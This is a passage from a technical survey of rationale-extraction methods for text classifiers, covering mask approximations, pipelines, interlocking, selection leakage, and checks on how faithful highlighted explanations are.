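Gumbel-softmax replaces the yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1. It adds random noise to the log-probabilities of keeping and dropping a word, divides both by a temperature and applies a softmax. Without the noise, a selection probability of 0.7 would give a mask value of 0.54 at a temperature of 5 and 0.9998 at a temperature of 0.1. The predictor receives the word's vector multiplied by this value, and the gradient can flow back through the multiplication. Bao and colleagues used this method in the model that generated their machine rationales because it converges faster and more stably.

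In the "straight-through" variant, the model rounds the value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor, but computes the gradient as if it hadn't rounded. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) uses this variant and lowers the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training.

The third approximation, the HardKuma distribution, comes from *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019). Each draw starts as a random number between 0 and 1 from the Kumaraswamy distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters that the selector sets for each word. The method stretches the range slightly, for example to between −0.1 and 1.1, and then values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. With both parameters at 0.5, about 16% of draws are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1 and the rest are fractions. The expected number of words kept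 has an exact formula, so developers can specify what share of the text to keep instead of searching for a suitable λ₁.

| Method | Mask values the predictor receives in training |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0 or 1 |
| Gumbel-softmax | Fractions |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 0 or 1 |
| HardKuma | 0, 1 or fractions |

Fractional mask values weaken the restriction on the predictor. If "film" has a mask value of 0.1, its vector shrinks to a tenth of its length but keeps its direction, and the predictor can learn to amplify it. With Gumbel-softmax, developers can switch to a hard mask after training, but by then the predictor may rely on these shrunken vectors. HardKuma can produce fractions even at test time, because it uses the expected value when a fraction is the most likely outcome. A mask value of 0 still excludes a word fully, but the words shown as selected may have reached the predictor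 at different strengths.

HardKuma's selections matched human annotations better than REINFORCE's did. Bastings and colleagues report that 89.8% of the words HardKuma selected for a beer's palate came from sentences annotators had marked for that aspect, compared with 80.5% for their reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' REINFORCE-based model. Both models selected 7% of the text.

### Training the selector first

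With human rationales, developers can avoid the gradient problem by using a pipeline. They train the selector on the mask loss alone and then train the predictor on the selected text, so no gradient has to pass between them.

DeYoung and colleagues tested two pipelines. The first, which Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a small recurrent network to classify each sentence as a rationale or not. Another network with essentially the same architecture then predicts the label from the chosen sentences. The second pipeline uses BERT for both steps. In both pipelines, the selector learns to distinguish the marked sentences from randomly sampled unmarked ones. On two datasets of short texts, including e-SNLI, the BERT selector classifies individual tokens instead.

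The predictor in these pipelines trains on the text that annotators marked rather than on the selector's output, so it first encounters the selector's mistakes at test time. A jointly trained predictor encounters such mistakes throughout training and can adapt to them.

Joint training can also pull the selector away from the human marks, because the classification loss favours words that make the label easier to predict. It can also lead to selection leakage, where the choice of words itself signals the label. In a pipeline, the selector gets no feedback from the predictor, which avoids this pull but also means the selector cannot learn when the predictor needs more context. Pipelines also depend on having enough marked texts. Lehman and colleagues' version can select only whole sentences, so it poorly suits datasets where annotators mark single words.

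### Cutting the text with another model's scores

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) presents FRESH, a three-step pipeline that doesn't need human rationales.

1. Train a BERT classifier on the full texts and use it to score every token. The score can be the attention from the start token in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the heads, or it can come from gradients.
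2. Keep a fixed number of tokens, either those with the highest scores or the unbroken stretch with the highest total, and delete the rest.
3. Train a new BERT classifier on the shortened texts.

In the first section's example, keeping the two tokens with the highest attention weights would give the second classifier only "surprisingly dull". Those weights may explain the first classifier poorly, but this doesn't matter for the second, which never receives "The film was". The explanation therefore applies only to the second classifier's prediction.

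Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with a BERT version of Lei and colleagues' joint model. The table shows the macro F1 of the best variant of each:

| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Clinical trial results | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
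| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH scores higher than the joint model on four of the five datasets and is much more stable. On film-review sentences, FRESH's scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.82 over five random seeds, while the joint model's ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The best joint run beat every FRESH run, which suggests that the joint model can perform well but is hard to train. The comparison also puts the joint model at a disadvantage. Because it tended to select everything or nothing, Jain and colleagues cut its selections to a fixed length at test time, so its predictor may have had to label texts of a length it hadn't trained on.

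They then added human rationales for 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the training texts on two datasets, clinical trial results and MultiRC. To use these rationales, FRESH needs a separate selector, which learns from both them and the selections based on the first classifier's scores. The rationales improved FRESH's label prediction slightly on the clinical trials and not at all on MultiRC. With a mask loss added, the joint model improved considerably on the clinical trials, where it had done worst without the rationales, but not on MultiRC. Its results on the clinical trials still varied a lot between runs.

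To test plausibility, Jain and colleagues showed people only the selected text and asked them to guess the label. Three people judged each of 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions, and the majority answer counted. The figures are the shares of correct answers when the text was an unbroken stretch, except that human rationales appeared as the annotators had marked them:

| Source of the text | Film reviews | MultiRC |
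|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| FRESH | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Joint training | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Random stretch | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Jain and colleagues consider the FRESH selections "reasonably plausible". That seems fair for film reviews, although a random 30% of a long review is often enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film. On MultiRC, FRESH beat random text by four questions out of 100, which could easily be chance. It still kept nearly all of the classifier's performance there (0.67 compared with 0.68), so text that is enough for a classifier may not help a person much.

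### Collapse and interlocking

The all-or-nothing selections that Jain and colleagues saw come from the penalty on each word kept. Suppose the classification loss is cross-entropy and the two labels are equally common. A predictor that sees no text can give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. If the penalty is 0.4 per word, keeping "surprisingly dull" adds 0.8 to the loss, so selecting nothing gives a lower total even if those two words would allow a perfect prediction. With no penalty, the selector can keep the whole text, and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. Developers have to find a penalty between these extremes, and in many of the 20 settings that Jain and colleagues tried on each of three datasets, the joint model failed to reach the intended length.

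Under mask supervision, the loss for a marked word grows without limit as its selection probability approaches 0, as does the loss for an unmarked word as its probability approaches 1. DeYoung and colleagues report that joint training without marks degenerated on MultiRC and on a set of commonsense questions, while with marks the model's selections overlapped with the annotators' on both. But on the two datasets with the longest documents, which average more than 3,500 tokens, the overlap was zero with or without marks.

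A model can also select a sensible amount of text and still get stuck on the wrong words. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this problem interlocking and illustrates it with a text of two sentences, one more informative than the other. The selector keeps one sentence and the predictor specializes in one. The losses are:

| | Predictor specializes in better sentence | Predictor specializes in worse sentence |
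|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps better sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps worse sentence | 20 | 2 |

Suppose training starts badly and the selector and predictor both settle on the worse sentence, for a loss of 2. If only the selector switches, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor hasn't learned to use the better sentence. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20. Training therefore never reaches the loss of 1 that would result if both switched.

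The paper proves that this trap comes from the objective itself. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a linear function of the probability of selecting the better sentence. The lowest loss that any predictor can achieve at each probability is the minimum of these lines, which is a concave curve. Its low points are at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice, so training can move toward always selecting the worse sentence.

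Under certain assumptions, soft attention avoids the rise in loss that can trap a selector on the worse of two sentences. But its best solution usually gives some weight to both sentences and can give more to the worse one. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proposes A2R, which adds a second predictor that uses the selection probabilities as soft attention weights. The selector is trained to help both predictors label accurately and to keep their outputs close. After training, developers discard the soft-attention predictor, so only the selected text determines the label.

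Training the selector on human rationales can also weaken this trap. Suppose an annotator marked the better sentence, and the selector keeps it with probability p. While the predictor is stuck on the worse sentence, the expected loss is 2 + 8p, which pushes p towards zero. Adding a mask loss of −ln p moves the minimum to p = 0.125. The predictor then receives the better sentence in one draw out of eight and can begin to learn from it. This only works if annotators mark the informative words. If they had marked the worse sentence, the same term would help keep the model in the trap.

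Marking a quarter of the training texts can give most of the gain from marking all of them. Yue and colleagues trained a model first on a quarter of the texts with marks, then on the rest without them. On MultiRC, its token F1 was 55.4%, compared with 23.9% without any marks and 59.4% with all of them. On film reviews, the gain from a quarter of the marks was much smaller, from 28.1% to 30.4%.

They also used marks to train the predictor directly. They looked for runs of at least three words that annotators had not marked but that a selector trained without marks had picked, such as "received a lukewarm response". They treated these runs as shortcuts and trained the predictor to give every label the same probability when it sees only those words. This limits what the predictor learns from a phrase even if the selector selects it. But annotators often leave good evidence unmarked, as Zaidan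 and colleagues' instructions allowed, and the method could then teach the predictor to ignore that evidence.

### Pretrained encoders, single models and teachers

Larger pretrained models usually improve text classification, but for several years they made selectors worse. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) uses an older recurrent network for HardKuma because it performed at least as well as BERT. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of model on beer reviews, using Lei and colleagues' design trained without human rationales. A one-layer recurrent network reached a token F1 of 41.8% for aroma, while BERT reached only 32.0%. In 48% of the test texts, the BERT model predicted the right label even though it selected at most a fifth of the human rationale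 and at least 30% of its selection was punctuation or function words.

Yuan and colleagues trace this to BERT's contextual vectors. By the last layer, the vectors within a text have mixed so much that they are too similar for the selector to distinguish important words from unimportant ones reliably. Their method, PLMR, uses the first seven layers of a single BERT model to select words and the remaining five to predict the label. The last two selecting layers discard tokens in stages, so that irrelevant words stop influencing the others. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, which makes it less likely to adapt to bad selections. PLMR reached a token F1 of 64.0% for aroma, compared with 49.1% for the best earlier method with BERT.

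Because PLMR splits one network, it may not guarantee that the predictor uses only the selected words. In the paper's formulas, the predictor receives the masked text, but BERT's upper layers normally receive contextual vectors from the lower ones. If PLMR passes on those vectors, those for the selected words can carry information from the deleted words, as they do under attention.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) drops the restriction altogether. Its single model classifies the full text and also outputs a mask value between 0 and 1 for each token and each label. To train the mask, Brinner and Zarrieß blend the vectors of low-scoring tokens with padding, which carries no information, and run the altered text through the same model. A mask counts as better if the kept words lead to the correct label and the remaining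 words don't. The model does not learn to classify the altered texts, so it cannot adapt to a poor selection, which prevents interlocking.

On film reviews, this model had a classification F1 of 0.975, compared with 0.930 for a select-then-predict model and 0.965 for an ordinary classifier. The lead over the ordinary classifier is about two reviews in a test set of 200, and Brinner and Zarrieß attribute it to variation between training runs. When each method highlighted as many tokens as the annotators marked, token F1 was 0.544 for their model, 0.508 for the select-then-predict model and 0.626 for a model trained on human rationales. To the extent that training succeeds, their mask describes what the classifier uses, but it does not prevent the classifier from using anything else.

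Dai and Goebel keep the hard mask but replace the human annotator with a larger model. They first train a select-then-predict model based on BERT-base, the teacher. A smaller student then learns from the labels while matching the teacher's selection probability for each token and its label probabilities. Matching the selection probabilities supervises the student's mask, as human rationales would, but with graded targets that exist for every training text. Dai and Goebel point out that if the student learned only from the teacher, the method would be similar to FRESH.

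On film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, with about 10% of the tokens kept, the teacher raised the accuracy of a student based on BERT-small from 88.1% to 90.6%, and of one based on BERT-mini from 86.3% to 89.2%. With the teacher, both students were more accurate than models of their own size that read the full text (88.9% and 87.7%), but those models had no teacher. The students also copied the teacher's label probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better selections.

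Dai and Goebel deliberately do not measure quality by agreement with annotators. They argue that if a model has learned to predict cancer from the name of a hospital in a radiology report, a selector should highlight the name, because this reveals that the prediction may be unreliable. Mask supervision would train that selector to highlight the symptoms instead. With a hard mask, the predictor would then no longer see the hospital's name, but a classifier that reads the full report could still use the name while its explanation looked more convincing.

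## What each design can guarantee about the predictor

A classifier's architecture can limit what it uses, regardless of the training data or how well training went. Whether an explanation reflects such a limit depends on two properties of the design: whether a word's weight can be exactly zero, and whether the weight acts before or after the encoder mixes information between words.

### Zeros and mixing

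Take two reviews that consist only of the phrases "not good" and "very good", and a model that labels a review positive if its score is above zero. The word "good" contributes +1 on its own. The encoder adjusts its vector to fit the word before it, which adds −2 after "not" and +0.5 after "very". Suppose the annotator marked only "good" in both phrases, and attention supervision worked so well that all the attention rests on "good" (softmax can only approach this). The scores are

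"not good": 1 × (1 − 2) = −1

"very good": 1 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.5

A word with no attention weight gives the two phrases opposite labels, even though their explanations are identical. The attention loss is zero for both phrases, so minimizing it does not undo the encoder's adjustment.

A hard mask at the same point in the model would give the same result. If it deletes the contextual vector for "not" and keeps the one for "good", the score is still −1. But if the mask deletes "not" and "very" before the predictor's encoder runs, the predictor receives only "good" in both cases, so the score is +1 in both and "not good" is misclassified. The straightforward fix is for the selector to pass on "not" as well, so the reader also sees it.

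A2R, the method from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, uses both designs. Its two predictors share encoder parameters, but one encodes the masked text while the other encodes the full text and then weights the encodings. The mask restricts only the first predictor, which is the one developers keep.

The other requirement is exact zeros. Sparse attention can produce them by replacing softmax with a function such as sparsemax, which subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, using the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. For the first section's scores of 0, 1, 0, 2 and 3, the threshold is 2 and "dull" gets all the weight. If "dull" scored 2.5 instead, the threshold would be 1.75, and the weights would be 0.25 for "surprisingly", 0.75 for "dull" and exactly zero for the rest.

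In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) compared selectors that multiply the original word vectors by sparse weights, so a zero weight removes a word before the predictor encodes anything. Sparsemax gives developers no direct control over the number of zeros. With fusedmax, a variant that favours unbroken stretches of text, the average share of words kept in film-review sentences ranged across five random seeds from 14% to 100%, which means excluding nothing. Their own method, SPECTRA, caps the total weight and doesn't require the weights to sum to one. At test time they also set a very low temperature, which pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

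The same kind of layer has also been used to align words between two sentences, where it multiplies vectors that an encoder has already mixed. A zero there removes a word's vector, but the word's influence may survive in its neighbours' vectors. In "not good", for example, the vector for "good" may still carry the effect of "not" after the vector for "not" is removed.

A further weakness of fractional weights is that the predictor receives each word's weight along with the word. If a selector gives "film" a weight of 0.3 in negative reviews and 0.6 in positive ones, the reader sees "film" highlighted in both, but the predictor can use the weight to distinguish the reviews. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) train a selector on human rationales using Gumbel-softmax. They blend each word's vector with that of a placeholder, which fades unselected words instead of deleting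 them.

In the sentence-weighting network of Zhang and colleagues, mixing stops at the end of each sentence. Its weights are never exactly zero, but the same network with sparse weights could exclude whole sentences. The two properties combine as follows:

| Weight and where it acts | Can it be exactly zero? | Does it act before mixing? | Words that the design is certain to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
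| Softmax attention on contextual vectors | No | No | None |
| Sparsemax attention on contextual vectors | Yes | No | None |
| Hard mask on contextual vectors | Yes | No | None |
| Probabilities on separately encoded sentences | No | Yes, between sentences | None |
| Gumbel-softmax mask on words, not rounded | No | Yes | None |
| HardKuma or SPECTRA mask on words | Yes | Yes | Those with a weight of zero |
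| Hard mask on words | Yes | Yes | All unselected words |

PLMR belongs in the third row if its mask multiplies vectors that BERT has already mixed across tokens, as Yuan and colleagues' pruning formulas suggest.

### The guarantee and its conditions

For a hard mask on words, the limit has an exact form. Write x for the text, m(x) for the mask that the selector computes from it, m(x) ⊙ x for the masked text and f for the predictor. The model's prediction is f(m(x) ⊙ x), and for any two texts x and x′,

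if m(x) ⊙ x = m(x′) ⊙ x′, then f(m(x) ⊙ x) = f(m(x′) ⊙ x′).

If two texts are identical after masking, they get the same prediction, because the predictor receives the same input. This requires developers to switch off any random operations used in training, but it holds whatever the predictor has learned, regardless of the loss function or dataset. Attention does not provide this guarantee, because "not good" and "very good" can have the same weights and the same highlighted word but get different predictions.

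The guarantee holds only if the mask contains exact zeros and ones when the model labels new texts. The mask can contain fractions during training if developers round them afterwards. HardKuma and SPECTRA give a weaker guarantee, which applies only when the two texts have the same selected words and the same weights on those words.

The predictor must also compute its own vectors from the selected words alone. It can share parameters with a network that reads the full text, but it can't use that network's vectors, because they carry information from the deleted words. The masked text must be the predictor's only input. If placeholders mark the deleted words, the masked text also shows how long the original was and where the selected words stood. Joining the selected words without placeholders removes this information.

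*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls the property "certification of exclusion" and describes it as a guarantee that unselected input makes no contribution to the prediction. This is too strong for the model as a whole. The selector processes every word, so changing an unselected word can change the mask and therefore the text the predictor receives. The formula implies only that a change to unselected words cannot change the prediction unless it also changes which words the selector passes on.

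The guarantee also doesn't cover how the predictor uses what it receives. Guerreiro and Martins trained one alignment model on ordinary sentence pairs and another on the same pairs plus 30,000 examples designed to discourage the model from assuming that a sentence follows from another if it repeats the other's words. On pairs where the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow, the model trained only on ordinary pairs was right about 0.5% of the time and the other almost always, though the two extracted similar alignments. Guerreiro and Martins conclude that the extra training changed how the model uses the alignments after extracting them.

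### When the choice of words carries the label

Suppose every review in a dataset contains the words "The" and "film". The selector processes the whole review, predicts its label, and passes on only "The" if the label is negative or only "film" if it is positive. The predictor then just has to learn which word goes with which label. For example, the selector reduces "The film was surprisingly dull" to "The", and the predictor correctly classifies the review as negative.

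This model is as accurate as its selector, and its explanations are as short as possible. The guarantee also holds, because every review that the selector cuts down to "The" gets the same label. But the selector encodes the label in its choice between the two words, neither of which is a reason for that label. This is a case of selection leakage.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that training a selector and predictor together can favour masks that encode the label. In their setup, a penalty grows with the number of selected features. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution selects at most one feature, whose position identifies the label. When the input leaves the label uncertain, different masks can encode different label probabilities.

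They demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits, using L2X, an earlier method that trains a selector and predictor jointly. Limited to one pixel out of 784, L2X identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. A separate predictor that could not have learned the code was correct 11.4% of the time on the same pixels, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

Selectors can also leave out words that determine which other words matter. For example, a review might begin with "Film" or "Cinema" to show what the rating is for. The label of "Film: dull plot, comfortable seats" depends on "dull plot", but if the heading were "Cinema", it would depend on "comfortable seats". A selector can pass on the relevant phrase without the heading, and the predictor will still be right. Jethani and colleagues prove that the penalty on selected features favours omitting such headings, because including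 them increases the penalty without improving accuracy. In their tests on artificial data, one input number determined which others mattered, and three joint methods selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, had already described the problem for text and called it "degeneration". In their example, the selector passes on the first word for one label and the last word for the other. They also saw suspicious selections in practice. From a beer review that included "looks pretty gross" and "no head, no lacing", a selector with access to a predicted label picked out ". looks", "no" and "no".

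Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make the fullest objection to select-then-predict explanations in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They use the term "Trojan explanations" for highlights that carry information in a way the reader wouldn't expect. Highlights can encode this information in the positions of the selected words or in arbitrary features of the text, such as commas for one label and full stops for another. A predictor can also assign one label by default whenever the selected text contains no evidence for the others.

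To find out whether real masks carry such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess each model's prediction from the zeros and ones alone, without any words. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues' model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Long film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
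| Clinical trial results | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

These results show that the masks contain information about the label that a predictor could use. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, the results don't prove that the predictors use the shape of the mask. A mask that simply marks the relevant words could also have a shape that predicts the label, for example if critics put their complaints near the end of a review. The scores are also low compared with how well such models classify, so the predictors are unlikely to rely mainly on the shape of the mask.

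In their other failure case, the selector uses no code. They imagine a model whose selector has learned to imitate human rationales, and give it this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In the training data, "Iran" predicts a negative label better than "disappointed" does, since people also write "not disappointed". Annotators avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector therefore infers a negative label from "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which predicts negative.

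Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, although the predictor never received either word. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a "dominant selector". A reader might suspect a problem if "The" were highlighted, but here the highlighted word looks like an understandable mistake, which makes the worse one hard to notice.

### What the proposed remedies restrict

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, prevents the predictor from learning to infer the label from which features the selector keeps. The predictor trains on random masks that keep each feature with a probability of one half, so the choice of features carries no information about the label. The selector then learns to choose features from which this predictor can predict the label accurately. In the example with "The" and "film", both words would appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the predictor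 would not learn to associate either word with a label.

On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate. When Jethani and colleagues gave its selections to a separate evaluator, which had also trained on random masks, accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 11.4% for L2X's selections. On the artificial data, REAL-X always selected the number that determined which others mattered. But in one of these tests, 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for a joint version of the same method.

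Random masks reduce the damage from a dominant selector but don't eliminate it. Suppose 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative. If a selector passes on the word only after predicting a negative label, and is right 90% of the time, a jointly trained predictor learns to be 90% confident that a review is negative when it receives "disappointed". A predictor trained on random masks would be about 60% confident, which matches how well the word alone predicts a negative label. But the selector could still have chosen "disappointed" because "Iran" appeared elsewhere in the review.

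Yu and colleagues instead restrict what the selector can leave out. They add a second predictor that predicts the label from the unselected words. They train the selector to keep the main predictor accurate and to make the second predictor's loss larger than the main predictor's by a set margin. Selecting only "The" would then fail, because the second predictor could still predict the label from "film was surprisingly dull".

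The test used short beer reviews, with selections that averaged about eight words. A classifier that read the full text was 87.1% accurate.

| Selector | Accuracy from selected words (%) | Accuracy from unselected words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| The same, with an opponent | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector that receives a predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same, with an opponent | 85.3 | 73.6 |

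In the third row, as one would expect from a code, eight words gave almost the same accuracy as the full review, but the rest of the review was nearly as informative. The opponent made a large difference to this design but only a small one to Lei and colleagues'. Even with the opponent, the unselected words predicted the label far better than chance, so the selections remained incomplete.

An opponent also can't detect a signal that is selected along with the real evidence. If the selector selects "The surprisingly dull" from one review and "film surprisingly good" from another, the unselected words contain little evidence, but the predictor can still rely on "The" and "film". Only the length penalty discourages selecting the extra word.

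Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order of steps, called predict-select-verify. The predictor labels the full text, the selector finds a part of the text that supports this label, and a final check confirms that the same predictor gives that part alone the same label. They train the predictor on both full texts and randomly highlighted ones so that it can handle both. The selector cannot pass a label to the predictor through its selection, because the predictor has already labeled the full text, and producing the explanation does not reduce the model's accuracy.

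Predict-select-verify guarantees that the highlighted words are enough for the prediction, but unlike a hard mask, it excludes no words from the predictor. The first section's classifier, which could use either "film" or "surprisingly dull", would pass the final check with "surprisingly dull" as its explanation, although "film" could also have produced the label.

### How far human rationales close the gap

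Jethani and colleagues' proof assumes a penalty on the number of selected features, so it doesn't apply to a mask loss, which penalizes crude codes heavily. If a selector passes on only "The", the mask loss penalizes each marked word it drops as well as the unmarked word it keeps. Under joint training, the selector can still benefit from adding a small signal to the marked words, because doing so lowers the classification loss.

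Suppose the selector keeps the marked words and also selects "The" in negative reviews to signal the label to the predictor. Raising the selection probability of "The" from 0.1 to 0.6 increases that word's mask loss by 0.81. If the signal raises the predictor's probability for the correct label from 0.7 to 0.95, the classification loss falls by 0.31. Carton and colleagues average the mask loss over all tokens, so the signal adds 0.16 to the mask loss in a five-word sentence but only 0.0024 in a text of 336 tokens, the average length in MultiRC. The signal would therefore lower the total loss unless the mask loss had a weight of at least 1.9 in the short sentence and about 127 in the long text.

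Words that annotators mark inconsistently are even easier to use, because their selection probabilities are already close to 0.5 and a tiny change moves them across the threshold. Carton and colleagues list leakage between the selector and the predictor among the risks of joint training.

In a pipeline, the selector gets no feedback from the predictor, so they cannot develop a code together. If the predictor also trains on the text that annotators marked, as in DeYoung and colleagues' pipelines, any code it learns must already be in their marks.

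However, the marks often do contain information about the label, because annotators mark reasons for the label they consider correct. In the mixed review about Iran, an annotator who thought it positive would mark "Interesting", and one who thought it negative would mark "disappointed". To imitate them, a selector has to estimate the label from the full text, even if its training data contain no labels. Mask supervision alone can therefore produce a dominant selector. For example, if "Iran" occurs mostly in negative reviews, the selector can learn to choose "disappointed" whenever it appears beside "Iran".

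The leak is more direct in HateXplain. Normal posts have no marked words, so a perfectly supervised selector passes nothing on, and the predictor only has to recognize an empty input. The selector therefore does the classifying for these posts, and the explanation is blank. In e-SNLI, the marking rules differ between labels, and Carton and colleagues suspect that this is why a model trained on the marked words is nearly perfectly accurate.

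MultiRC is the most favourable of the usual datasets. The task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is correct, but the marked sentences are those needed to answer the question. Right and wrong answers to the same question therefore have the same marks, so the marks alone can't be used to tell them apart.

This is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg consider necessary for a trustworthy select-then-predict model: a selector that summarizes the text without access to the final task. They know of no model that achieves this. A pipeline trained on MultiRC's marks comes closer than joint training, which exposes the selector to the label through the classification loss. It also comes closer than FRESH, which takes its selections from a classifier already trained on the labels. For sentiment or hate speech, where annotators mark text because it supports a label, training the selector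 separately is not enough to meet the requirement.

### What a developer can check

A limited guarantee is still useful if people can check whether its conditions hold and where its limits matter. A developer can test a hard mask by holding the selection fixed, replacing every unselected word with a random one, and running the predictor again. The output should be exactly the same. If it changes, information is bypassing the mask, perhaps through shared contextual vectors.

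The developer can then test the selector by replacing unselected words in the original text one at a time. Most replacements should not change the selection. If changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" changes the selected word from "disappointed" to "Interesting", the test has exposed the hidden influence of "Iran" on the selection. Replacing single words won't reveal every combination that matters, but the developer knows to look for changes in the selection, because the design guarantees that an unselected word can affect the label only by changing the selection.

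A separate evaluator trained on random masks, like the one Jethani and colleagues used, can test for codes. If the model's own predictor is much more accurate than the evaluator on the selected text, the selection probably carries information beyond the words themselves. A weak evaluator would produce a similar gap, so the evaluator's accuracy on ordinary partial texts needs to be checked first.

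A single attention map does not allow a comparable check. The map for "not good" puts all the weight on "good" and does not show how the encoder adjusted "good" to account for "not". Changing "not" to "very" reverses the label without changing the map. Developers can test an attention model by changing its input, but they would have to test every word, whatever its weight.

Someone who receives only a highlighted text can't run these checks, because they require access to the selector and the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an imaginary model that reads a long, mixed review of a book holder, highlights only the word "nice" and predicts a positive label. A customer can't tell from this whether the review's comments about sturdiness mattered. The predictor didn't receive those comments, but the selector may have used them to choose "nice".

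## Checking supervised attention against other measures of word influence

In 2019, two papers disputed whether attention weights explain a classifier's output. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures of a word's influence. The gradient estimates how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's vector, and leave-one-out deletes the word and records the change in output. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between attention and gradients in recurrent networks ranged from only 0.08 to 0.47 across seven classification datasets. In a simple model that doesn't mix information between words, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter found this test convincing but objected to the weight-swapping test from the "waste" and "was" example, because Jain and Wallace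 had searched for new weights separately for each text, detached from the part of the model that computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to give the same outputs with different attention. They found such models for some datasets, but the new weights were usually less informative. A simple model that used them to weight the words of film reviews had an F1 of 0.700, compared with 0.905 with the original weights. They concluded that whether attention explains the output depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) then argued that anyone who wants faithful scores for input words should use methods designed to produce them.

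The dispute was about attention trained only on labels, and Jain and Wallace named human rationales as a promising way to improve it. Researchers can test this with attribution methods, such as gradients and leave-one-out, which score each word's influence on the output. If supervising attention makes a classifier rely more on the words people marked, those words should also score higher under attribution methods that were not used in training.

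### What human judges prefer

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) retrained the supervised and unsupervised versions of Zhang and colleagues' sentence-weighting network and asked people to compare their explanations. The supervised version classified 90.0% of 200 film reviews correctly, and the unsupervised version 88.5%. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw two copies of each review with its label. Each copy highlighted the three sentences that one of the models had weighted most heavily, and the workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label.

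On the 166 reviews that both models classified correctly, the workers preferred the supervised highlights for 43%, the unsupervised ones for 20%, and neither for 36%. They preferred the unsupervised highlights to three random sentences by 57% to 16%.

In one negative review, ordinary attention gave the most weight to a plot sentence about three men selling drugs to raise money. The supervised version gave the most weight to a complaint that the film's jokes aren't funny. The complaint is the better reason for a negative label. But the workers saw only the review, the label and the highlights, so they would have given the same answers if the same highlights had come from an unrelated model. Their preference shows that the supervised network learned to pick the kind of sentence that annotators mark.

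Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both models got wrong. In these reviews, the supervised highlights tended to support the wrong label, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. This favours supervision, because a sentence that supports the wrong label is more likely to have caused the mistake. But the accuracies imply that both models got only about nine reviews wrong, and Strout and colleagues say the sample is too small to be conclusive.

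### Finding the most influential word

Zhong and colleagues compared attention with influence directly. Their classifier predicts the sentiment of one party in a sentence, the source, towards another, the target. In "I respect my collaborator", the source is "I", the target is "my collaborator" and the human rationale is "respect". They used two datasets. Good-For/Bad-For (GFBF) records whether one thing helps or harms another, and has about 700 source-target pairs for training. Multi-Perspective Question Answering (MPQA) records positive, negative and neutral attitudes, and has about 2,450.

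The classifier is a recurrent network with a single attention layer. Supervision raised its accuracy from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF and from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA. In a harder version of the task, where the classifier also had to detect pairs with no relation, supervision raised F1 from 60.4 to 65.4 on GFBF and from 32.7 to 37.6 on MPQA. On MPQA, 100 rationales (4% of the total) gave about half of this gain.

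To find the word that mattered most, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted label fell. They then ranked the words by attention and calculated two scores:

- Probes-needed is the position of the most influential word in that ranking.
- Mass-needed is the total attention on the words ranked above it.

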